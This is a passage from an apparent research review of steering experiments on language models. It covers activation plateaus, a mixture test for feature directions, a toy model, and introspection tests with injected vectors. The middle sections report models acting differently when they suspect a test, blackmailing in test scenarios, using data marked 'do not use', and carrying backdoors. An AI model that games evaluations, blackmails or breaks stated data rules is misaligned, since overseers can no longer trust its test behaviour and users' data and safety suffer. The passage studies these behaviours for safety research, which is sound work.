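Contrastive, SAE and random directions all give a flat stretch followed by a rise, so the shape of the curve doesn't distinguish them, but the location of the threshold can. If the plateau ends at 10° for a concept direction and at 30° for random differences, the later layers are unusually sensitive to the concept direction, and the variance of real activations doesn't explain why. This sensitivity doesn't show that the direction is meaningful, because a search for directions with the largest possible effect would also find low thresholds, whether or not those directions represented anything.

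The location also depends on the level that counts as a response. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim first used a single level for all directions, but sensitivity, measured with KL divergence, varied by a factor of up to about 70. The least sensitive directions never reached the level, while the most sensitive passed it at tiny angles. They switched to a separate level for each pair of directions, which fixed the problem within pairs, but angles from different pairs aren't directly comparable.

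Averaging can hide most of the important variation between directions. A mean KL divergence of 0.2 could come from 100 directions with a value of 0.2 each, or from ten with a value of 2 and ninety with no effect. Lee and Heimersheim mainly report means, and they acknowledge that the differences between baselines were less clear in the individual curves they examined.

A mean can smooth many sudden jumps into a gentle rise, while a median can suggest a common threshold that doesn't exist. If each direction produces a sudden jump, at angles spread evenly between 10° and 50°, the median curve stays at zero until 30° and then jumps to its full height. Effects also vary between starting points. In the comparison of wealth and gender directions with isotropic ones, the concept direction had the larger effect for most starting points at every angle, but sometimes for as few as 63% of them.

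The most sensitive random directions matter most for a claim about specificity. If five out of 100 random directions end the plateau as early as the concept direction does, the median random curve will look just as flat as if none did.

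## Testing mixtures of directions, and a toy model with known features

A low threshold along a direction shows that the later layers are sensitive to it, but they might be just as sensitive to the directions around it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim therefore compared directions with mixtures of them. If a model treats wealth and gender as separate features, a push that is half wealth and half gender should need to be larger than a pure one to end the plateau, whereas if only the size of the push matters, the same size should be enough. In Gemma-2-9B, pushes along mixtures of contrastive directions had to be slightly larger than pure ones, while those along mixtures of random directions had to be almost no larger.

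Heimersheim and Mendel conjectured in 2024 that a push along a pure feature would have more effect than a push along 0.99 of that feature plus a little of something else. This follows from the error-correction account of plateaus, because the correction has to let the features themselves through, as Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) argued in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*.

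### How the test works

The base activations come from the last tokens of 30 five-token snippets of web text, at layer 2. The experimenters take two directions, remove any part that lies along the base activation, and make them perpendicular to each other. If u₁ and u₂ are the results, scaled to length 1, a mixture is

u(φ) = cos φ · u₁ + sin φ · u₂

where φ = 0° gives the first direction, 90° the second, and 45° an even mixture. The test then has five steps.

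1. Rotate the base activation towards u₁, record how far the second-to-last layer moves at each angle, and take the median over the 30 snippets. Do the same for u₂.
2. Set a level at half the peak of the weaker curve, so that both curves are certain to reach it.
3. Find the angles α₁ and α₂ at which the two curves reach that level.
4. Find the angle α(φ) at which each mixture reaches the same level.
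5. Find the exponent p that best fits the equation below.

(sin α(φ) · cos φ / sin α₁)ᵖ + (sin α(φ) · sin φ / sin α₂)ᵖ = 1

The two terms in brackets are the coordinates of a point on a graph. The pure directions are always at (1, 0) and (0, 1), because each coordinate is in units of that direction's own threshold. The mixtures trace a boundary between those points, which is a quarter circle if p = 2 and bulges towards the corner of a square as p increases. For wealth and gender, the best fit was p = 2.40, and the measured points were on average 1.2% away from the fitted curve.

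Mixtures of these directions also make sense as steering vectors. When the experimenters gave Gemma the prompt "The other day I met someone who" and pushed along both directions at once, it wrote about a homeless woman with no money.

### What the exponent means

The equation comes from a simple model of how the later layers respond to a push v:

R(v) = F( Σ wᵢ · |fᵢ · v|ᵖ )

Here the unit vectors fᵢ are the directions the network might privilege, wᵢ is the network's sensitivity to fᵢ, and F is an increasing function.

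Suppose two perpendicular directions are equally sensitive, and a push of size 1 along either one ends the plateau. An even mixture of size s contains s/√2 of each, so it ends the plateau when 2(s/√2)ᵖ = 1, which gives

s = 2^(1/2 − 1/p)

For p = 2 this is exactly 1, so mixing makes no difference. For p = 2.5 it's about 1.07. As p grows, it approaches 1.41. In that limit, the directions have independent thresholds, and the mixture has no effect until one of its two parts reaches 1 alone. In a rotation, the size of a push is the sine of the angle, so if each pure direction ends the plateau at 20°, an even mixture with p = 2.5 ends it at about 21.5°.

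That's a small difference, but it would grow if a push were spread over more features. A push split evenly among k equally sensitive, perpendicular directions has to be k^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as a push along one of them to have the same effect. With p = 2.42, this is 6% larger for two directions, 49% for 100 and 82% for 1,000. The experiments only mixed two directions at a time, so the figures for 100 and 1,000 are extrapolations.

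Because F can be any increasing function, p doesn't depend on the shape of the response curve. The test only compares the sizes at which different pushes reach the same level, so a straight line, a gentle S and a sudden jump could all give the same p. The test is therefore more useful than the graded-response criterion for judging whether a direction is special. It also distinguishes having a plateau from being special, since a random direction can have a plateau and still give p = 2.

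### Why p has to exceed 2

At p = 2, the features can't all produce larger responses than their mixtures. The sum in the response model becomes vᵀAv, where A is a square matrix with one row for each dimension of the activation. A has at most one independent axis per dimension, and the response in any direction is a weighted average of the sensitivities along those axes. If the axes are equally sensitive, every direction gives the same response. If one axis has a sensitivity of 9 and another has 1, an even mixture of the two has a sensitivity of 5, which is more than that of the weaker axis.

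Superposition makes this worse, because it requires more features than dimensions. For example, take three equally sensitive features in a flat plane, with 60° between neighbouring ones. At p = 2 the sum is 1.5 in every direction, so the features would not be privileged. At p = 4 it is also the same in every direction (1.125). At p = 6 it is 1.03 along each feature and 0.84 halfway between two neighbouring ones. So p > 2 makes it possible to privilege more directions than there are dimensions, but doesn't guarantee it.

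### Results by type of direction

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested three kinds of direction that might be features. The contrastive directions covered 14 concepts (such as honesty, refusal and tense), 10 natural languages and 9 programming languages. The SAE directions were the 33 most active on a sample of web text. The third kind came from MELBO, which searches for the pushes at an early layer that change later activations most (*Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, Mack and Turner, 2024).

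There were also three controls: isotropic random directions, random-difference directions, and principal components, which are the axes along which real activations vary most. The last column of the table shows the result of the formula above for the mean p.

| Direction | Mean p | 95% interval for the mean | Median p | Extra size needed by an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 2.30 | 6.2% |
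| SAE | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 2.19 | 4.3% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 2.16 | 3.3% |
| Random-difference | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 2.02 | 0.8% |
| Isotropic random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 2.02 | 0.5% |
| Principal component | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 1.97 | 0.5% |

The contrastive result is the clearest, and the SAE interval also lies above all three control intervals. The MELBO result is much weaker, since its interval starts at 2.01, barely excluding 2, and overlaps with every control interval. MELBO directions also have an advantage because researchers find them by searching for peaks in the response. A mixture of a peak with something else will usually produce a lower response than the peak alone, whether or not the peak is a feature.

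The principal components are a useful control because they rule out the explanation that p exceeds 2 for any direction along which activations vary a lot. If that were true, the principal components should have had the highest values.

Random-difference directions are the strictest control. Each one averages 30 differences between unrelated texts, so it mixes whatever features were active in 60 snippets, and on the error-correction account its p should be close to 2. The comparison therefore suggests that contrastive directions are concentrated on something privileged in the network, but doesn't show that it is the concept they are named after. An "honesty" direction made up mostly of features for a formal tone might exceed 2 just as easily.

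### Could a linear network give the same result?

The response model assumes that the two directions don't interfere with each other on the way to the later layer. If they do interfere, p can exceed 2 even in a linear network with no privileged directions. Although u₁ and u₂ are perpendicular at layer 2, the changes they cause near the end of the network may not be. Suppose those changes are equally large and the cosine between them is ρ. An even mixture must then be 1/√(1 + ρ) times as large as a pure push to cause a change of the same size. If ρ = −0.1, the changes partly cancel, so the mixture must be 5.4% larger and the test would give p ≈ 2.36.

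The quality of the fit can't exclude this, because the boundary for ρ = −0.1 stays within about 1% of the one for p = 2.36, and the measured points for wealth and gender were 1.2% away from their fitted curve. The controls don't exclude it either, because random pairs should have positive and negative cosines about equally often, which would leave p centred near 2.

Cancellation could explain the contrastive result only if most contrastive pairs cancelled. There's no obvious reason why they should, and the vectors in a large set can't all point away from one another. Reversing one direction in each pair would be an easy test. If cancellation is responsible, ρ becomes positive and p falls below 2, but if the response model is right, p stays the same because the formula ignores the sign of each component.

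### Replication and rotation

The contrastive result also held in five other models, from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Yi and Aya families. It held with different layers, different levels that count as a response, different measures (KL divergence or cosine distance) and different text sources, including Chinese Wikipedia and computer code. Straight pushes gave the same result as rotations. The mean p was between 2.24 and 2.63 across all these variations. These checks cover only the contrastive directions, and the SAE result comes from a single SAE in Gemma.

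The experimenters excluded pairs of contrastive directions with a cosine of 0.1 or more, which removed 210 of the 528 possible pairs. For example, the directions for natural languages all start from the same English sentences. Making two such directions perpendicular would remove a large shared part, and what remained might no longer represent the labeled language.

In another experiment, they took 40 contrastive pairs and gradually turned each direction towards a random one. The median p fell steadily from about 2.4 to about 2.0. So the effect depends on where the directions point, and the fitting procedure doesn't produce it for just any pair. (Cancellation between two directions would probably fade in the same way, so this doesn't settle the question about linear networks.)

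### A toy model with known features

No one knows the true features of a language model, so none of these experiments can show that p > 2 identifies them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim therefore ran the test on a small network whose features are known by design. The network comes from Dmitry Vaintrob's *A tale of three theories* (2026). Its input is a list of thousands of entries, each of which is one feature. Two entries are 1 and the rest are 0, with Gaussian noise added to all of them. The network has to recover the list without the noise after passing it through far fewer neurons than there are entries.

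In this version there were 1,024 neurons and 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384 features. The network computes

y = c₂ · Eᵀ tanh³(c₁ · Ex)

where x is the noisy list, E is a random matrix whose entries are 0, 1 or −1, and c₁ and c₂ are two numbers that the experimenters tuned to reduce the error. The tanh³ function does the cleaning, because it shrinks small inputs far more than large ones. An input of 1 gives 0.44, while an input of 0.1 gives only 0.001.

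With 8,192 features, pushes along either of two inactive features alone ended the plateau at sizes of 4.1 to 4.3. An even mixture of the two ended it at 4.70, and a typical random direction at 5.93. The mixture needed a push about 12% larger than the pure directions did, which corresponds to a p of roughly 3. Over 80 pairs of features, the median p ranged from 3 to 3.4 depending on how many features shared the neurons, and was highest with the most features. p fell towards 2 as the experimenters turned the directions away from the true features, and random directions gave 2.

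This is the only design in this line of work where the right answer is known, and the test gave that answer. Directions that were only roughly correct, with a cosine of about 0.8 to the true features, gave a p of 2.3 to 2.6, similar to contrastive directions in language models. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim conclude that the language-model figures are probably a lower bound on p for true features. That would follow if language models resemble the toy model, but even a perfectly aligned direction in a language model might have a p of only 2.3.

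The toy model is much simpler than a language model. It has two layers, its features are either on or off, and its matrix E is untrained. Vaintrob chose tanh³ to simplify the theory, and describes a standard activation function such as ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with 0) as more realistic. Because tanh³ suppresses small inputs by design, the toy model shows that the test can detect built-in error correction, but it provides little evidence about whether training would produce it. The pushes were also very large, since the plateau ended at more than four times an active feature's value of 1. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim put little weight on the exact values of p.

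In a later paper, *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), the same two researchers trained a toy network with 50 ReLU neurons to compute a simple function of 100 features. With the usual squared-error loss, the network learned half the features and ignored the rest. With a fourth-power loss, which penalises large errors more, it learned all 100 about equally well and encoded each in five to seven neurons. The paper doesn't apply the mixture test, and it leaves open whether error correction would appear in deeper networks. Running the test on this network would show whether p exceeds 2 when the way a network handles interference is learned rather than designed.

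### What a high exponent leaves open

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried to find features without labelled prompts by searching for the directions with the highest p. In preliminary experiments, the search turned up directions with a high p that didn't otherwise behave like features, so they now regard p > 2 as necessary but not sufficient for a direction to be a feature. This seriously limits the test as evidence for a named concept. A researcher who finds p = 2.4 for a "deception" direction has learned that the model responds to it more than to its mixtures, but would still need other evidence that it represents deception.

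They also accept that plateaus may have other causes, such as general robustness near typical activations, or a pull back towards the region of real activations that doesn't rely on fixed feature directions. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, similarly suggest that a plateau may end where an activation leaves the region typical of training data. On either view, the difference between contrastive and random directions would need another explanation. Perhaps contrastive directions lead out of the typical region, or into a neighbouring part of it, faster than their mixtures do.

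### Why SAE directions can look random and still exceed 2

The SAE result is compatible with the earlier finding that the plateau ends at about the same angle along SAE directions as along random differences. The two experiments measure different things, because the mixture test divides out each direction's threshold before fitting p. Suppose the plateau ends at 30° along each of two SAE directions and two random-difference directions, so a comparison of thresholds finds no difference between the two kinds. Using the mean values of p, the plateau would end at about 31.5° along an even mixture of the SAE directions and at about 30.3° along an even mixture of the random-difference directions, a difference the mixture test would find.

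In the response model, a feature's threshold depends on its weight wᵢ. A feature with a small weight has a high threshold, even if the network privileges it over mixtures of it with other features. A random direction contains small amounts of very many features, some with large weights, and their combined effect can end the plateau as early as the single feature does.

The choice of SAE directions may also matter. The mixture test used the most active ones, while the threshold comparison included features chosen at random. The mixed results for SAE directions in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* came from inactive features. The mixture test used only 33 directions from one SAE, so it's hard to know how far the 2.28 figure generalises.

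Combining SAE directions can also make them look more random. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* found that the response to a push towards a real activation was steepest at an average length of 20.6, compared with 26.2 for a push towards a random point. The average was 24.8 for arbitrary combinations of SAE directions, close to the random figure, and 21.7 for combinations that kept some of the angles found in real activations, close to the real one. Part of this gap arose because the arbitrary combinations lay further from the starting point. But a real activation in that model used about 21 SAE directions, and with p = 2.28 an even mixture of 21 would need a push about 21% larger than a single direction. A weak preference for single features could therefore be hard to see in any experiment that pushes along many of them at once.

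## Experiments on behaviour: random and unrelated steering vectors

Random vectors usually change a model's behaviour much less than concept vectors of the same strength. But in a 2026 experiment, a vector for where a book sits on a shelf changed how often a model resorted to blackmail about as much as a vector designed for that test. So when a concept vector changes behaviour more than random vectors do, that is weak evidence that the named concept caused the change.

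### The bookshelf vector

Safety researchers worry about evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises a test and behaves better than it otherwise would. One way to check is to steer the model away from the idea that it's being tested and see whether it misbehaves more. Anthropic does this with its Claude models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, repeated the method on GLM-5, an open-weight model released in February 2026. Smith describes the results in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news article.

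The institute's team made its main vectors from texts that contrast an evaluation with deployment, meaning ordinary use. For controls, it used unrelated contrasts, such as "She placed the book on the bottom shelf" and the same sentence with "top" in place of "bottom". It added the vectors at every layer while GLM-5 worked through a scenario in which it could commit blackmail. The team also tested the model on maths and tool use to check that steering hadn't badly damaged it.

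The bookshelf vector changed the blackmail rate about as much as one of the evaluation vectors did. Steering towards "bottom shelf" typically led to blackmail, while steering towards "top shelf" often led the model to write that it was in an evaluation, and it then didn't blackmail anyone. Smith gives no percentages, so it's unclear how similar the two effects were.

The team still believes that Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real evaluation gaming, but wants more work before anyone relies on them. That seems right. Even if both vectors raise the blackmail rate by 20 percentage points, the evaluation vector might do so by making the model less aware of the test, and the bookshelf vector in some other way. We couldn't detect this difference from the blackmail rate alone.

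The routes may also overlap, since the bookshelf vector changed how often the model mentioned a test. The difference between the two shelf sentences may include part of the model's representation of evaluations. The bookshelf vector would then be a poor control, because it was supposed to contain none of that representation, though nobody could have known this from reading the sentences.

### Opposite signs and curves that turn around

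Smith argues that the effect "isn't just generic noise" because adding and subtracting the vector have opposite effects. This is evidence against simple damage, which should look similar in both directions. But a small push along a random vector should also have the opposite effect when reversed. For example, a vector that adds 1 to the log-odds of blackmail raises a starting rate of 30% to 54%, and the reversed vector lowers the same starting rate to 14%. Opposite effects are therefore good evidence that a direction represents a concept only if random directions don't also produce them.

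The effects on GLM-5 didn't always grow steadily with strength, either. Smith mentions that a single vector could make the model less likely to say it was in a test and also less likely to misbehave in the runs where it didn't say so. These changes push the overall blackmail rate in opposite directions. The invented figures below illustrate this, assuming the model never blackmails after mentioning a test.

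| Strength | Runs that mention a test | Blackmail in the other runs | Overall blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 50% | 20% |
| Moderate | 40% | 45% | 27% |
| High | 20% | 25% | 20% |

Both middle columns fall steadily, but the overall rate in the last column rises and then falls. A researcher who plotted only the overall rate might look for a special mechanism at moderate strength, or conclude that high strength had no effect. Plotting the middle columns separately would avoid both mistakes.

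### Anthropic's controls

The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) gives the most detailed account of Anthropic's method. The experimenters suppressed SAE features and contrastive directions related to evaluations. In one experiment, another model tested Claude in 50 scenarios designed to bring out bad behaviour. Suppressing a feature for "fake or suspicious content", or a direction contrasting fictional with real scenarios, increased several kinds of concerning behaviour.

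In one scenario, Claude was training a content filter, and some of the available user data was labelled "do not use". Claude normally left that data out. When the "fake or suspicious content" feature was suppressed, it used the data while acknowledging that this broke the rules.

As a control, the experimenters perturbed random SAE features with the same strength. The strongest effects of the evaluation-related vectors significantly exceeded the whole distribution of effects from these random features. This is a better control than isotropic noise, because SAE features come from real activations, and a distribution shows how much the effects of unrelated directions vary. However, comparing only the strongest effects favours the evaluation vectors. If ten vectors had no special effect, there would be a 40% chance that at least one landed in the top 5% of the random distribution. A fairer comparison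 would draw many random sets of ten features and compare the strongest effect in each set with the strongest effect among ten evaluation vectors.

Anthropic also considers whether its vectors mix evaluation awareness with alignment. If a vector represented both "this is a test" and "behave ethically", suppressing it would cause bad behaviour even if awareness played no part. Anthropic can't rule this out but considers it less likely, partly because the contrasting prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour. The GLM-5 result weakens that argument, because the bookshelf sentences don't mention good or bad behaviour either, and their vector still changed the blackmail rate.

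Some of the evidence in the system card doesn't depend on steering. During training, the "fake or suspicious content" feature became more active on tests of this kind. The experimenters also sampled 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model, ten for each of 100 prompts. Among the responses that didn't mention a test, the activity of the evaluation features predicted misbehaviour slightly better than chance. This correlation can't be a side effect of steering, because the model wasn't steered, but it explains little of the variation in behaviour.

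Anthropic repeated the steering tests on later models. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes its report on Claude Opus 4.6, in which one evaluation vector raised misaligned behaviour above the normal rates of Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. The other evaluation vectors and the random controls had "substantially smaller effects". The result would be more persuasive if most of the evaluation vectors had clearly outperformed the random ones.

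Alexa Pan collected the rates of misaligned behaviour from several of these reports. The last column of the table gives each increase in log-odds, which makes changes from different starting rates easier to compare.

| Model | Without steering | Steered against evaluation awareness | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12% | 18% | 0.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8% | 17.5% | 0.89 |
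| Claude Mythos Preview | 1.6% | 2.2% | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.5% | 3.2% | 0.25 |

The increase in Opus 4.6 is 14 times that in Opus 4.7 when measured in percentage points, but only 3.5 times when measured in log-odds. Much of the apparent difference comes from Opus 4.7's very low baseline rate of misbehaviour.

Small increases are also hard to compare with a control. If runs are independent, the Opus 4.6 increase would reach two standard errors with about 100 steered and 100 unsteered runs. The Opus 4.7 increase would need about 4,500 of each. A random control would need the same number to show that an increase of that size was specific to the evaluation vector.

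According to Pan, vectors made from different sets of prompts had broadly similar effects. The vectors might all capture evaluation awareness, or they might share something more general that any contrast between two kinds of text would produce. Testing several unrelated contrasts like the bookshelf one would help distinguish these explanations.

The vectors may not remove evaluation awareness, either. In one unrealistic test of Opus 4.6, a tool that translates activations into words found signs of unspoken awareness in 98% of cases. Steering reduced this only to 62%.

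Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by training a model to behave in a known way during tests, so that they know exactly which behaviour steering should remove. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* describes a model trained to add type hints (labels for the kind of data a piece of code expects) during evaluations but not during deployment. Steering made the model act as if it were deployed. But a vector that only disrupted the model's coding style could also remove the type hints, so it is still important to compare the results with those from random and unrelated vectors.

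### Random vectors that did little

In other experiments, random vectors had much less effect. *As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) studied why models write disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI". Eight open models wrote them more often when the prompt used the chat template, the formatting that marks who is speaking. In three of these models, Maczan found a direction that increased the disclaimers when added and reduced them when removed. A random direction of the same size had little effect.

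Another example comes from *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment*, which steered Qwen3.6-27B at one layer with a vector derived from 270 pairs of prompts contrasting an automated grader with a human evaluator. Even the sign of the effect depended on the scenario. Pushing towards the automated grader made the model behave worse in scenarios about murder and corporate espionage, and pushing the other way made it behave better. In a blackmail scenario, pushing towards the automated grader slightly improved the model's behaviour, and pushing the other way had no effect.

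In a comment on *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment*, a reader reported a quick replication that included a Gaussian vector as a control. The table shows six of the personality traits on which the reader scored the model. The last column gives the average absolute change from the unsteered model.

| Vector, at strength 0.3 | Agreeableness | Openness | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy | Power-seeking | Average change |
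|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77 | 84 | 34 | 21 | 5 | 19 | – |
| Original | 62 | 68 | 34 | 30 | 5 | 33 | 9.0 |
| Evaluator only | 68 | 77 | 44 | 37 | 15 | 42 | 12.5 |
| Criterion only | 70 | 80 | 27 | 21 | 2 | 13 | 4.5 |
| Gaussian | 78 | 87 | 31 | 23 | 2 | 24 | 2.8 |

The Gaussian vector changed the scores much less than the original vector did. The "criterion only" vector had an effect closer to the Gaussian one's, and it lowered power-seeking, whereas the original raised it. The effect therefore seems to come mainly from who does the grading. Most of the evidence for this came from comparing vectors made from related contrasts, and the Gaussian control added little.

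Random vectors can also work as well as the intended one. Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried in *Ghost Hunt* to switch off backdoors (hidden behaviours that a secret trigger activates) in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. A direction derived from six questions that Anthropic had used to detect such models worked no better than random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user looking for a backdoor wouldn't know the trigger. So a direction can be good for detecting a behaviour but no better than a random one for changing it.

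*Behavioral Couplings (2026)* tested whether a steering vector for one behaviour would produce another, unrelated one. In Qwen3.5-9B, it did so only after a round of fine-tuning that the paper calls "formation". Whether a vector is unrelated to a behaviour therefore depends on the model's training as well as on the meaning of the words. But each condition had only ten questions with one answer each, so a behaviour that appeared in none of the ten answers could still have a true rate as high as 26%.

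### Why the results differ

No experiment has varied the model, the task and the type of control one at a time, so explanations for these differences are partly guesswork. One likely factor is how likely the behaviour already is without steering. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a rate from 50% to 73%, but from 1% to only 2.7%. If GLM-5's blackmail rate was near 50% without steering, many vectors could have raised or lowered it substantially.

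The Sonnet 4.5 results fit this explanation. Without steering, an earlier version of the model misbehaved slightly more often than the final version, and suppressing evaluation-related directions increased its misbehaviour by more. But the earlier version also mentioned tests less often, so the two versions differed in more than their closeness to misbehaviour.

The effect of a random vector also depends on the behaviour being measured. Blackmail is one of a few plausible actions in a scenario built around it, so a small change in their relative probabilities is enough to produce it. Answering an English prompt in Chinese requires repeatedly producing Chinese tokens, which a random vector is very unlikely to cause. This may be why Srivastav's random control produced so few Chinese characters.

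Long tasks can also magnify small effects. If a model makes 20 decisions during a scenario and has a 2% chance of misbehaving at each one, it will misbehave at least once in 33% of runs. If a vector raises the chance at each decision to 4%, that share rises to 56%. The same vector might look harmless in a test with one short answer.

Another difference is that the GLM-5 team steered all layers at once, while Qwen3.6-27B was steered at only one. Vectors added to the residual stream at successive layers add up. If each of a model's 40 layers adds the same vector of length 1, the total has length 40. If each layer adds a different random vector of length 1, the vectors mostly point in unrelated directions and the total has a length of only about 6.3. Vectors made from the same two sentences are likely to be similar at neighbouring layers, so an unrelated contrast would accumulate much more than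 different random vectors at each layer, even at equal strength per layer.

In *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Hua points out that Anthropic steered only the middle layer of Opus 4.5. Steering made the model mention tests less often but had little effect on misalignment in the results Hua discusses, although Pan's figures show that misalignment increased in the automated audits. Hua suggests steering several layers and searching for the best combination. That would probably make the evaluation vectors more effective, but the controls would need the same search. Otherwise, the experiment would compare the best of many evaluation-vector settings with a single arbitrary control setting.

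How the control vector is made probably matters too. The bookshelf vector is the difference between two real activations, and adding such a difference has larger internal effects than adding isotropic noise of the same length. Smith describes making each vector from just two sentences, so accidental differences between them aren't averaged out. An unrelated contrast is therefore a stricter control than a Gaussian vector, and GLM-5's strong response to one doesn't contradict Qwen3.6-27B's weak response to Gaussian noise.

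### Changing the strength

Even a vector with a clear effect may not have the same effect at every strength. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one vector that steers a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steered the model towards a different task but, when added together, steered it towards a third, unrelated task.

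This is a serious problem for anyone who names a vector after its effect at one strength. If a researcher tested Hewitt's vector at only one of the four strengths, it would look like a direction for a single task. Even a full response curve for that task might show only a rise and then a fall, without revealing that the model had switched to a different task. But Hewitt searched for vectors with this property, so the result shows that they exist, not how often contrastive vectors behave this way.

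Usable steering strengths also have an upper limit, because steering too strongly makes the text incoherent. *What Can We Actually Steer? (2025)* found large differences between behaviours below that limit. Steering raised the hallucination score by as much as 60 points, but often failed to impose formatting rules such as starting every sentence with a vowel. The paper interprets the ease of steering hallucination, deception and power-seeking as a sign that they have "distinct, coherent representations". The size of the effect doesn't establish this, because the bookshelf vector also had a large effect on blackmail, even though the position of a book is unrelated to blackmail.

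*What Can We Actually Steer?* also found that ten examples were enough to find a working direction, but that vectors made from 100 or more could be applied more strongly before the text broke down. Averaging probably explains the difference. If each pair of prompts contributes a concept part of length 1 and an unrelated part of length 5 in a random direction, averaging ten pairs shrinks the unrelated part to about 1.6 and gives the vector a cosine of 0.53 with the concept. With 100 pairs, the unrelated part shrinks to 0.5 and the cosine rises to 0.89. At the same total strength, the vector from ten pairs pushes much less along the concept and much more along unrelated directions.

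*Steering Might Stop Working Soon* tested models of different sizes by steering them against facts they knew. The range of steering strengths that changed the answer without breaking the output narrowed as models got larger. The post suggests that steering against a clear fact may do more harm than steering against a vague belief, such as whether the model is being tested, so the range could be wider for evaluation awareness.

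Random controls are harder to interpret when the range of usable strengths is narrow. A random vector usually needs far more strength than a concept vector to change the answer, and the text may become incoherent before the vector is strong enough. The vector will then appear to have no effect on the answer, even if the model would have responded with the same kind of jump at a higher strength.

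## Experiments on self-report: detecting an injected vector

In some experiments, researchers add a vector to a model's activations and ask it whether it notices anything. At least one model appears to answer using a dedicated mechanism with a threshold, so the graded-response criterion would be partly right here. But the mechanism responds to many directions, and Claude models sometimes report an injection even when the vector is random, so the threshold isn't specific to the injected concept.

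### Asking the model

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) told Claude models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into their activations and would do so on half the trials. The models then had to say whether they detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. To make a vector for a word such as "oceans", Lindsey recorded the model's activation on a request to talk about oceans and subtracted the average activation for 100 other words. The injection started just before the question and continued while the model answered.

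A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, claimed to detect a thought, and only then named the right concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when the injection was about two-thirds of the way through the network and at the right strength. Strengths of 2 and 4 times the concept vector's length worked best. With no injection, none of the released models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials.

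The order matters because adding an "oceans" vector makes the word "oceans" more likely. A model could start with "I am thinking about" and then fill in the steered word without detecting anything unusual. Answering "yes" first is harder to explain this way, since oceans have no particular connection with the word "yes".

The result depends heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it said yes in 20% of trials without an injection and 42% of trials with one. Only 2 of the 50 answers with an injection suggested that the model had recognised what was happening.

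### Random and negated vectors

Lindsey also injected random vectors. The model detected none until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, when it claimed to detect a thought in 9 of 100 trials. It made no such claims in the 100 trials without an injection. The detection rate is low but unlikely to be luck. If random vectors made no difference, all nine claims would fall in the injected trials only about once in 600 times.

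The 9% and 20% figures aren't directly comparable because the model also had to name the concept when a concept vector was injected, and a random vector has no correct name. The gap in detection alone is therefore probably wider than these figures suggest.

The model is unlikely to have detected a concept that the random vectors happened to contain. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random vector at strength 8 typically has a component of only about 0.125 along any given concept's direction, far below the strengths at which concept vectors worked best.

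Random vectors may have had to be longer to be detected because they had no meaning, or because they disturbed the network less. The second explanation is plausible if Lindsey drew them isotropically, since isotropic perturbations in GPT-2 also had less effect than others of the same length. Negated concept vectors are a better-matched control, because they have the same length as the originals and lie along the same axes. The opposite of "oceans" has no obvious meaning, yet at strength 4 the model detected negated vectors about as well as the originals.

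With both random and negated vectors, the model claimed to detect thoughts about unrelated things such as "mirror", "water" and "Pennsylvania". Lindsey suspects that the model made up the content, but thinks the detection may be genuine.

### Evidence carriers and gates

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the mechanism in Gemma3-27B, an open model with 62 layers. They measured whether the model detected an injection separately from whether it named the concept. When they injected 500 concepts at layer 37 and strength 4, the model reported an injection in 38% of trials, compared with 0% when they injected nothing. The rate varied widely between concepts. The model never detected 63 of them and detected 55 at least 90% of the time.

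They analysed the feed-forward layers with transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but imitate what a layer computes. In the later layers they found "gate" features that promote the answer "no". The gates they studied most closely are most active when there is no injection, and pushing the model either way along a concept direction suppresses them. When they injected a concept but reset 200 gates to their normal activity, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the suppressed activity into runs without an injection raised detection to as much as 25.1%.

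Features in earlier layers, which Macar and colleagues call "evidence carriers", suppress the gates. Each carrier becomes more active as the activation moves further along the carrier's preferred direction. Some carriers are specific to a topic, such as one for geological terms that responds to "granite", and others respond to many concepts. No small group of the hundreds of thousands of carriers is essential. Resetting 441,000 of them lowered the detection rate from 38.6% to 13.8%.

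Such a system could also respond to random vectors, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose 100,000 carriers point in evenly spread directions in Gemma's 5,376-dimensional space, and each carrier's activity equals the push's component along its direction, or zero if that component is negative. A push of length 1 along one carrier's direction raises that carrier's activity by 1, but it also slightly raises the activity of about half the others, by a total of about 540. A random push of the same length produces almost the same total. A gate that depends on the total would therefore respond to the push's length and hardly at all to its direction. If carriers did not respond to small inputs, a random push would have to be longer to trigger the gate, because few carriers line up closely with it.

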